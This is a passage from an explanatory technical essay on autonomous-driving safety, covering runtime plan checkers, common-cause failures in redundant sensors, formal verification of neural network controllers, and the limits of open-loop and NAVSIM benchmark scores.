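| DriveSafer | DiffusionDrive on 12,146 recorded NAVSIM scenes | Scenes scoring zero: 653 → 340 | 154 plans still left the road |
| CLRE | VAD on 220 simulated Bench2Drive routes | Collisions: 117 → 97 | 71% of routes still unsuccessful |
| AutoAgent0 | SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, a simulator test of rare situations | Successful routes: 63.4% → 83.4% | Collisions, and stops with no safe way past |
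| TNO's design | TransFuser++ in 160 simulated encounters with a vehicle running a red light | Collisions with that vehicle: 48 → 5 | Seven new collisions with roadside objects |

DriveSafer's gain came mostly from the map. The number of plans that left the road fell from 448 to 154, while the score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. The map gave the check reliable information about the road's edges, but the check relied on the planner's own predictions of where other road users would go. Sural and Rajkumar assume that the car knows its position to within a lane's width, so this improvement depends on localisation that a mapless car lacks.

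CLRE's parts each seem to help. On 36 of the routes, removing the test against predicted positions raised collisions from 10 to 17, and removing the layer that contains the radar limit raised them to 16. The radar limit caps speed using a stopping-distance calculation, which allows 20 m/s when a closing obstacle is 60 m ahead. But the fallback is weak because it makes no attempt to reach a safe stop. It follows the centre of the route at the speed the car already had, subject to the radar limit. The planner and CLRE together also took about 0.23 seconds a step, too slow for the simulator's 20 steps a second, so the simulator paused until they finished.

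AutoAgent0's results show a conflict between avoiding collisions and completing routes. Adding only the rule-based check reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but it also reduced successful routes from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often could only stop. Better detection raised success to 74.0% and cut collisions to 0.050. Letting the car attempt recovery manoeuvres raised success further, to 83.4%, but also raised collisions to 0.145. An assessor might well prefer the version without these manoeuvres, if its stops are safe. In a separate comparison on 160 routes, braking whenever an RSS distance was too short reduced success from 63.8% to 55.6%.

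Part of AutoAgent0's gain probably comes from better sensors and detection. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the checker's detection software comes from BridgeDrive, a planner that also uses lidar. BridgeDrive alone completed 85.0% of the routes, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 did with the full AutoAgent0 system. Choosing a recovery action also takes seconds, which is acceptable when the car is stuck behind an obstacle but too slow when a pedestrian steps out.

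In TNO's design, the fallback caused new crashes. All seven collisions with roadside objects happened at one junction, where the conventional planner tried to steer around the other vehicle more sharply than the car could turn. Even including these, the design cut collisions from 48 to 12. TFv6, a newer network that Janssen and colleagues tested without a checker, had eight collisions in the same encounters, none with roadside objects. The checker clearly helped the older network, but in these tests a better network did at least as well without one. All 160 tests were variations on one type of event, so they provide little evidence about other dangers.

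### When the checker shares the controller's errors

In TNO's experiment, the checker used TransFuser++'s detections of other vehicles, but the simulator gave it those vehicles' exact speeds and lanes, and a perfect map. A real car would not have such perfect inputs. If TransFuser++ failed to detect the vehicle running the red light, the checker might have no vehicle to check against.

Many plan filters rely on the network's own list of objects, which is their central weakness. If fog hides a lorry from the network, the filter also finds an empty lane and accepts the plan. It can still catch a plan that drives into a lorry the network has detected. CLRE's test shows that such mistakes are common enough to matter, but Hu and colleagues warn that wrong predictions can invalidate its clearance estimates, so CLRE doesn't formally guarantee safety. Its radar limit does not depend on those predictions.

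*AutoAgent0* measures how much perception matters by replacing the checker's detections with the simulator's exact information. This raised successful routes from 83.4% to 90.3% and eliminated roughly two-fifths of the remaining failures. The rest persisted even though the checker had the correct positions.

Giving the checker its own perception helps only if the checker and the controller make different mistakes. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several architectures and notes that a second model of the surroundings can reveal an error in the first only if the second does not contain the same error at the same time. Combining the two models can reduce false alarms, but it may lead engineers to develop them together, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Two separately trained detectors can also share a dirty camera, a gap in the training data or a labelling rule that leaves out fallen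 loads.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a way to make the second system work differently from the first. Its fallback perception groups sensor readings into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian, without using machine learning. Engineers can analyse these rules much more easily than a neural network. This kind of checker can detect a solid object in the lane, but it cannot identify a red light or interpret a police officer's hand signal, so it is better suited to preventing collisions than to enforcing the whole traffic code.

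### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose the controller and the checker each fail in one situation out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million situations. Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a common cause, such as fog, which defeats both. The probability becomes

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

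or once in 200,000 situations, about 500 times as often. Almost all of this comes from the common cause, since coincidences contribute only about 9 × 10⁻⁹.

Common causes also limit the benefit of improving the individual systems. If both become ten times as reliable, the joint failure probability falls by a factor of 100 when they are independent, but only by a factor of ten if the common cause still accounts for 5% of failures. Adding a third system that also fails in fog barely helps. In this example, common causes would have to account for fewer than one in 10,000 of each system's failures before chance overlaps between independent failures caused more joint failures than common causes did.

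The same multiplication is what makes redundancy so attractive for testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the method behind BMW's first approved automated driving system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example, the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002, and the chance that at least two sensors fail is

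*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testers who didn't look inside the system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as with the calculation. Werling and colleagues state that the calculation assumes independence, which they justify in this first analysis by the use of a camera, a lidar and a radar.

The 1,000 encounters are too few to test that assumption. If two sensors failed together in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, but the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such case. Testers can look for common causes of failure, for example by driving in fog or covering the windscreen with spray, but they can only test the causes they think of.

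Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by assuming that the probability of two subsystems failing together is at most *cp*², where *c* = 1 would mean independence. With a majority vote among three subsystems, the chance of missing a danger is then at most 3*cp*². They argue that tests on the order of 10⁵ hours could therefore support a claim of one safety-critical sensing error in 10⁹ hours. This argument holds only while *c* stays small. In the 5% example *c* is about 500, and at *p* = 10⁻⁵ it would be about 5,000, because the probability of common-cause failure falls in proportion to *p*, not *p*².

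A majority vote also needs answers that can match, such as "brake" or "don't brake". Three systems that estimate the path of a lane may give three different curves. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a Mobileye presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, solves this with a primary system, a "guardian" that judges its answer and a fallback that supplies another. The result is wrong if the guardian accepts a wrong primary answer, or if it rejects the primary answer and the fallback is also wrong. Either case requires at least two systems to fail. If each system fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is at most about 3ε², but common causes of failure invalidate this calculation in the same way.

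### Lidar, radar and maps as a second opinion

Mobileye and Waymo both keep additional sensors and maps as part of their safety argument. Under its *True Redundancy* approach, Mobileye wants a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel that each detect everything relevant, rather than sensors that each contribute part of one picture. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (Mobileye, 2020) describes this as developing two completely separate self-driving systems. Waymo combines its extra sensors and HD map with the separate trajectory check described earlier.

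Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also object to feeding all the sensors into one jointly trained network. They analyze an artificial problem in which two sensors are easy to interpret and a third is hard, and prove that separate training with a majority vote reduces the error to the order of ε², while joint training stays at about ε for a long time. The easy sensors already give the right answer in nearly all examples, so little error is left to drive learning from the hard one. This is a plausible explanation of how a network could fail to use a good sensor, but an artificial problem cannot show how often that happens in real cars. Mobileye also sells the kind of system it recommends.

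Tesla argues that a second sensor creates conflicts. In August 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety, asked which sensor should take precedence when either conflicts with the cameras, and said that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer. In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had presented some evidence at a computer vision conference. In one example, radar repeatedly lost track of a car that was braking hard while the camera-based software followed it. In another, radar contributed to needless braking near a bridge. These are real faults, but Tesla chose the examples, and they involve the radar it used at the time.

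Simple arithmetic gives a fairly clear answer to Musk's question. Suppose two independent sensors each miss an obstacle with probability *p* and report a nonexistent one with probability *g*. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the chance of a miss falls to *p*², but the chance of a false alarm roughly doubles to 2*g*. If both must agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to *g*², but the chance of a miss roughly doubles. With two sensors, a designer must therefore choose which error to reduce, and Tesla is right that a noisy radar can make a car brake more often for no reason. With three such sensors and a majority vote, both probabilities fall, to about 3*p*² and 3*g*².

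Removing the radar stops it from disagreeing with the camera, but the camera can still make mistakes. The crashes that NHTSA is investigating in glare, fog and dust are a reason for concern, because radar is much less sensitive to those conditions. Radar still may not have prevented them, since Tesla's software would have had to detect the vehicle or pedestrian in the radar data and act on it in time.

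Wayve and Tesla object to HD maps mainly because they want to drive in places nobody has mapped. The daily map updates for the driverless trucks described earlier are good evidence that maps are a burden. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that lidar-based maps go out of date because few cars carry the lidar needed to update them. They propose building maps from lane markings, kerbs and poles instead, which ordinary cars can detect with cameras and transmit using little data.

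The danger of a stale map depends partly on how the car uses it. If the map supplies the path, an outdated lane line can guide the car into a barrier. If a checker uses the map only to reject plans, the same line is more likely to cause a needless stop, unless the controller has made the same mistake. The checker would still need the car's exact position and orientation, and it couldn't work on unmapped roads. A developer who wants the car to drive everywhere would have to decide whether it may continue on those roads without the check.

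Wayve is less opposed to extra sensors than Tesla is. It was phasing out the front radar on the Ford described earlier, but a Nissan prototype that uses its software has 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. More sensors can improve a network's perception, but if they all feed one network, the car still has only one estimate of whether the road is clear. An independent check requires a separate channel that can reject the network's plan.

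## What can be proved mathematically about the network?

Formal verification is done before the car is on the road and covers a whole set of inputs at once, including inputs that nobody has recorded. A runtime checker evaluates one plan at a time while the car is driving. For a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a safety property, the verification software tries to show that *f*(*x*) has the property for every *x* in *X*. The result is a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or no answer.

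### Two ReLU units by hand

Most current tools use bound propagation. They pass a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and compute a range guaranteed to contain every resulting output.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, the fog strength *s*, which runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense). Its output *y* is the number of degrees by which the fog shifts the steering. It has two ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

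*h*₁ = ReLU(*s*), *h*₂ = ReLU(2*s* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The steering is allowed to shift by at most 0.6 degrees. An engineer who tests only clear air and dense fog measures no shift (*y* = 0) in either case and misses the largest shift, which is 0.5 degrees at fog strength *s* = 0.5. That shift is within the limit, but a proof has to cover every fog strength in between.

The simplest method uses intervals. If *s* lies between 0 and 1, so does *h*₁. The input to the second unit lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ also lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.6, because the method treats the two units as independent when both depend on the same fog.

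Cutting the range into smaller pieces gives a tighter bound. With 16 equal pieces, the bound on *y* is highest for the piece from *s* = 0.5 to 0.5625. On that piece, *h*₁ is at most 0.5625 and *h*₂ is at least 0, so *y* is at most 0.5625, which proves the limit.

A method called CROWN avoids most of the looseness by keeping *s* in the formulas. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the two straight lines that enclose a ReLU unit whose input *x* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*:

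λ*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

The slope λ can take any value from 0 to 1. For the second unit, λ = ½ gives *s* − ½ ≤ *h*₂ ≤ *s*. Subtracting this from *h*₁ = *s* gives 0 ≤ *y* ≤ ½, which is the exact range. With λ = 0, the upper bound on *y* would be 1, so some tools also search for slopes that give tighter bounds.

In a real network the lines add some slack at every unit, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything. The software can then split the problem into cases, such as one where a particular unit is active and one where it is not. With *n* undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

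### A steering network in fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to networks that steer a car from camera images. They worked in CARLA, an open driving simulator, on a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter corners. The networks controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed at 8.94 m/s (20 mph). A conventional path-following controller drove through the arterial's two junctions, which the researchers excluded from every measurement.

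They first needed a limit on the steering error. The simulated car is 2.164 m wide and the lane 3.5 m, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m on each side. If the steering angle is wrong by a small constant amount Δδ, in radians, a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L* turns away from its lane at a rate of *v*Δδ/*L*. After *t* seconds its heading is wrong by *v*Δδ*t*/*L*, and it moves sideways at *v* times that angle. Over *T* seconds the sideways error grows to

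*y* = *v*²*T*²Δδ/(2*L*)

With *y* = 0.668 m, *L* = 3.005 m and *T* = 1.85 s, the largest tolerable error is

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668/(8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians

or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The lane, speed and wheelbase are measured, but the 1.85 s is a fitted constant representing how long a steering error persists before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the steering bias at which highway laps began to fail, then reused it on the arterial.

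Next they needed a set of images. At each point along the road they rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position, and blended them pixel by pixel:

*x*(*s*) = *x*(clear) + *s* × (*x*(degraded) − *x*(clear))

At *s* = 0 the image is clear, and at *s* = 1 it shows full-strength fog, night or low sun. The verifier then has one unknown number per image instead of thousands of independent pixels. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog. It matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time.

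For each blend, the software bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image, at one point for every 1.6 seconds of driving. As in the toy example, it divides the range of strengths into 16 pieces. It then averages the deviations over the whole route, counting left and right with opposite signs. A network passes if no choice of strengths, even a different one at each point, can push the average beyond 0.0120 in either direction. The arterial has 133 points, so trying ten strengths at each would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations, while computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

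The networks had to be small enough to verify. For each road, the researchers trained a larger "teacher" network with DAgger, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. They then trained two small networks to copy it, one on clear images only and the other on images from all four conditions. All of them stayed in lane for three laps in clear conditions. The proof adds no information about those conditions, because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition.

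| Road and training images | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | In lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed | 15,456 | In lane, proved | In lane, proved | In lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | 50,944 | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed | 101,888 | In lane, not proved | In lane, not proved | In lane, proved |

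The proof results match the lap results in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the mixed-trained network drove cleanly on the arterial in fog and at night, but there was no proof for either condition. The software found that varying the strength of the condition from point to point could push the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance. No uniform strength did so, and the laps could not have exposed this because CARLA applies each condition uniformly along the road.

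The agreement looks weaker when the margins are compared. On the arterial, the mixed-trained car had no proof for night driving, although it strayed at most 1.00 ft from the lane centre there, its best result in any condition. It did have a proof for low sun, where it strayed 2.19 ft, the full deviation the lane allowed.

### Does the bound explain the lane departures?

On the arterial, the car driven by the clear-trained network left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, but the computed bias at that strength was only 0.69 of the tolerance. The bias passed the tolerance at *s* = 0.41, where it was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, the bias was 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at *s* = 0.60, and the car again left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues write that these failures were "between the test cases the whole time" and that the intermediate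 strengths explain them.

The network did not receive these images during the laps, since every lap used full strength, and I expect such an explanation to involve images that it did receive.

 The car cannot have left its lane because of a fog strength it never met.

A third case is even harder to reconcile with their reading. On the highway, the clear-trained car left its lane in low sun, although the bias stayed within the limit at every uniform strength, intermediate or full, and exceeded it only in a sequence where the strength varied from point to point. Thus, in three of the five cases where a car left its lane, the computed bias was acceptable in the conditions the car actually drove in. The software was right to withhold a proof in all three, but it did so because of images that played no part in the failures, so the criterion evidently misses something.

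One likely cause is the averaging. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the software averages over a route that takes about four minutes. If the steering is wrong by five times the tolerance at ten consecutive points and perfect at the other 123, the average is 50/133, or 0.38 of the tolerance, and the network passes. Yet an uncorrected error of that size would take the car out of its lane in less than a second. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on the next. Ghalan and colleagues had tried judging each network by its worst image, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly. Averaging over a few seconds would fit their derivation better, though it would need more closely spaced points.

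The criterion also measures deviation from the network's steering on the clear image, which may itself be wrong. On clear laps of the arterial, the clear-trained car strayed by up to 1.37 ft of the 2.19 ft allowed. If only the remaining 37% is available for fog, a fog bias of 0.69 is too large and the failure is to be expected. This correction is crude, because the worst clear-weather error and the worst effect of fog may occur in different places or directions.

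Compounding errors may also contribute. The bound covers images from the recorded camera positions, and a car that has drifted off its line because of fog receives different images. The fitted constant of 1.85 s is supposed to allow for this, but a value fitted on one road may not suit another. The highway verdicts hold over a wide range of values for this constant, but shortening it by about a hundredth of a second would bring the arterial fog result of 1.01 back to the limit.

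The failures at intermediate strength are therefore untested predictions. Driving laps at *s* = 0.41 would test them, and Ghalan and colleagues plan further work of this kind. Even a failure there would need careful interpretation, because a blend differs from thinner fog. Real fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance. If dense fog leaves 0.7% of a distant lorry's contrast, fog that is 41% as dense leaves about 13%, whereas a 41% blend leaves about 59%.

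The experiment also differed greatly from ordinary driving. There was no traffic, so a proof of lane keeping doesn't show whether the car would stop for a pedestrian. The tolerance also shrinks with the square of the speed. At 30 m/s, a normal speed on a real highway, the same formula would allow a steering error of only 0.07 degrees.

### Following the car through time

Reachability analysis bounds where the car ends up, not just a single steering command. It computes every state the car could be in after each step, starting from any point in an initial set. If none of these states is a collision, the manoeuvre is safe for every starting point in that set.

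*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies emergency braking in front of a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, and another turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking command *u* between 0 and 1, twenty times a second. The car decelerates at 2.53 + 5.40*u* m/s².

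Suppose the car is 30 to 30.6 m from the obstacle and travelling at 10 to 10.3 m/s, and that bound propagation puts *u* between 0.4 and 0.6. The deceleration is then between 4.69 and 5.77 m/s². After one step of 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 29.485 and 30.1 m and the speed is between 9.71 and 10.07 m/s. Both ranges are slightly wider than before. The software repeats the calculation from the new ranges for up to 238 steps. The proof succeeds if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still positive.

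The main difficulty is that the range keeps widening, so after many steps it may include collisions that could never happen. Starting from smaller ranges and treating several steps as one calculation both help. The software can also work backwards from a collision to find all the states that could lead to one, then check that the car cannot reach them.

The calculation also assumes a bound on *u*. For a camera-based car, establishing that bound requires defining the set of all images the camera might produce 30 m from the obstacle.

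### A network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate the controller's input images. The controller steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its wing. The image generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that account for differences such as the visibility of the centre line. It outputs an image of 8 by 16 pixels, which goes directly into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and engineers can specify a range for each.

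Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering in each. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from most starting points on it with a small heading error. When the aircraft started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below ten degrees, the set of possible states shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft was near an edge and pointed outwards, where it probably has no room to turn back.

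The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each of their 10,000 training images was from the closest image the generator could produce. This check is useful, but the training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 m of one runway. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because the generator produced flawed images near the extremes. This hardly changed the measured distances, but it means the boundary of the "possible" images was partly a matter of judgement.

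In 2025, Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak applied a similar generator to the braking problem. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues have since resolved the remaining open cells and moved on to a version with colour images.

| Images (32 by 32 pixels) | Work by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved | Processor-hours |
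|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In most of the cells with collisions, the car could not have stopped in time even with full braking, at 7.93 m/s², from the first moment. Such cells make up about 32% of the grid. Working backwards from a collision proved more cells safe than any other technique. Almost all the unresolved colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed.

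Akinwande and colleagues built a new kind of generator for the colour images, with fewer than 29,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its only input besides the car's state is the height of the sun, so a proof covers a stated range of lighting instead of a range of numbers with no physical meaning. It reproduces unfamiliar simulator images better than the older generator, which has 130 times as many parameters. But they trained it on 150 drives in one simulated town, and they acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that its images match a real camera's. They also do not claim that their proofs account for every rounding error in the computer's arithmetic.

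*Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses a three-dimensional reconstruction of a place instead of a learned generator, and computes upper and lower bounds on every pixel as the camera moves through a given range. This ties the images to a particular scene, but the proof still depends on how accurate and current the reconstruction is. HD maps have the same limitation.

All of these methods require the vehicle's position. For example, the generator cannot produce the view from 30 m away from an obstacle unless it is given that distance. Even if the controller never computes its position, engineers therefore have to supply positions to the verifier as privileged information.

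### The largest networks so far

Verification tools can handle large networks if the question is narrow enough. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties it was given for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned whether limited changes to some or all pixels of a single photograph could alter its classification.

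| System | Size | What the tools tried to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Same class after limited pixel changes | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 by 52 pixel images | Still detects the object after small changes | 66 of 72 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same class if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
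| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same sign after limited pixel changes | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |

The figures in the table are for α,β-CROWN. The traffic sign result is useful to a safety assessor because a counterexample is a definite finding about the network. The transformers matter because their central operation, attention, is common in the driving planners that Guan and colleagues survey. Attention is hard to enclose tightly between straight lines. The transformers in the competition are tiny and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

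Akinwande and colleagues measured how attention affects verification in the braking problem. In ten processor-hours, they proved 120 cells with a conventional image network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with a larger attention network. The larger one was also more than twice as accurate at estimating distance, so a developer who chose the network that is easiest to verify would give up accuracy.

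The tools can also be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other problems. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of problems designed to catch false proofs. If a proof is used to support a safety case, the software that produced it needs an independent check.

Outside driving, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word under tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. The method relies on a safety factor of two, chosen because a smaller factor had let through false results, so it is not a strict proof. *NNV3* (2026) describes a verification tool that offers strict bounds and a faster sampling mode that gives a probability instead of a guarantee.

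Production driving models are much further from being verified. Elluswamy's example for Tesla has about two billion input values, roughly 650,000 times as many as the small transformers. Memory is also an obstacle, because the software has to store the coefficients of its bounding lines along with the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory by spreading this load over two processors, but the bounds became far looser in deeper networks. Another way of dividing the work reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds.

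### Nobody can write down the images

The other obstacle, which faster tools would not remove, is defining the images that a proof must cover. For the left turn, an engineer might want to prove that the car never drives into a pedestrian on the crossing. It is easy to state where the car must not go, but the engineer would also have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian on the crossing, in any clothing, posture and light, partly hidden by a van or pushing a bicycle. Nobody knows how to write that set down as conditions on pixels. Katz and colleagues met the same problem with a much simpler scene, since they would have had to define every image that looks like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) also finds no established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

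Researchers have mostly worked with sets of images that are easy to define. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that most work until then had focused on small pixel changes around a given image. The resulting set has little to do with what changes on a road. A small set leaves out the same street at dusk, but one large enough to include dusk, Ghalan and colleagues point out, also includes images that no camera could take, and the network will probably fail on some of those.

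Proving how a network will behave is difficult even when only the camera moves. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses indoor images from a camera that shifts or turns slightly, and the best tools proved 93 of 100. But the shifts are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 20 mph covers in about a millionth of a second.

An engineer could use a pedestrian detector to define the set of images that the proof covers, but the proof would then omit every pedestrian the detector misses. Using an image generator would omit pedestrians it cannot draw, and using a simulator would omit any that nobody modelled. In each case the proof applies to an approximation of what the camera sees on the street, and engineers can only check how close the approximation is by comparing it with recorded images.

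Proofs are much stronger when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses small networks with five inputs that describe the aircraft's state. Three tools in the competition settled all 186 questions about it, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of less than two minutes per question. Some of these questions originally took days. A learned planner in a modular car might be verifiable in the same way, over every gap and speed in its ODD. The proof would assume that the perception software had already found the van and the pedestrian, and to justify that assumption, engineers would again have to deal with a set of images they cannot define.

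## What can simulation show before the car meets traffic?

A simulator can test the complete controller on a left turn with a pedestrian and an oncoming van, because it generates the camera images as the drive unfolds. A proof about a camera-based network instead needs a set of images that engineers define in advance. But each simulated run covers only one course of events, and its result is reliable only to the extent that the simulated street matches a real one.

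### Comparing plans with a human drive

The easiest test to run does not require a simulator. Researchers give the network sensor data from a recorded human drive, have it plan the next few seconds, and measure how far the plan is from the driver's actual path. This is an open-loop test, because the plan has no effect on what the network receives next. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, so its next camera images depend on where it went.

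Distance from a human path is a poor measure of safety. Suppose the driver in the recording lets a van pass and then turns left at 5 m/s. A plan that starts the same turn one second earlier stays within about 5 m of the driver's position but may hit the van. A plan that safely waits for the next gap is 15 m away after three seconds, so it scores worse. The test also starts every plan from the human driver's position, so errors cannot compound.

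In 2023, two groups showed how easy it was to score well on such tests. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained on 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network received no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, its plans were on average 0.29 m from the human path, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner, and 1.03 m for UniAD. The command also revealed part of what the driver did next, because the researchers followed common practice and set it to "turn left" if the recorded driver went on to move more than two metres to the left within three seconds.

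In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected that the past positions came from a human driver rather than the network's own driving. They removed those positions, kept the car's current motion and the command, and scored all the planners the same way.

| Planner | Average distance from human path | Plans with a collision | Plans that cross a kerb |
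|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's motion as a planner input | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's motion as a planner input | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

The last column, a measure that Li and colleagues added, is the only one in which both camera-based planners beat the network without cameras. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing the current motion is usually right. When the researchers replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect anything, but its plans hardly got worse.

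Distance from the human path does not predict closed-loop performance either. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven planners. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest closed-loop score. The rank correlation between error and score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with higher scores. With so few planners, −0.36 could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues describe how a car following a plan with a small error can still stall, steer into another road user's path or brake abruptly.

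### What NAVSIM rewards

NAVSIM judges each four-second plan by calculating what would happen if the car followed it while everyone else moved as they did in the recording. The score is

100 × NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A serious failure on either makes the whole score zero. TTC rewards keeping a time margin before any collision, EP rewards progress and C rewards comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

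The human drivers in the recordings average 94.8. They lose points almost entirely for progress, where they achieve 87.5% of what the benchmark counts as possible; with full marks on everything else, their score would be (5 + 5 × 0.875 + 2)/12, or 0.948. The highest published score is now 95.6, which *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports for a planner called DriveSTA-Scale. The planner makes more progress than the humans (93.4%), but it scores 99.3 for avoiding collisions and 99.1 for staying on the road, where the humans score 100. Its higher total comes from covering more ground in four seconds, so it isn't evidence of the superior safety that a safety case needs.

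A developer who relies on average scores can also adopt changes that increase complete failures. In one of Rao and colleagues' experiments, two changes to the planner raised its average score from 94.75 to 94.93, but the number of scenes with a score of zero rose from about 230 to about 276 of 12,146 (1.89% to 2.27%).

Another reason for some scepticism about the top of the ranking is that Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test scenes themselves, which tends to inflate a planner's score. The runner-up scored 95.5, so the order of the leaders is very weak evidence of which planner is better.

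NAVSIM doesn't count the time a planner takes to produce a plan. DriveSTA-Scale took 0.35 seconds per plan on a data-centre processor, and ChainFlow-VLA, an earlier planner with a score of 94.8, took 1.29 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels 7 m in 0.35 seconds and 26 m in 1.29 seconds.

### Closed-loop scores

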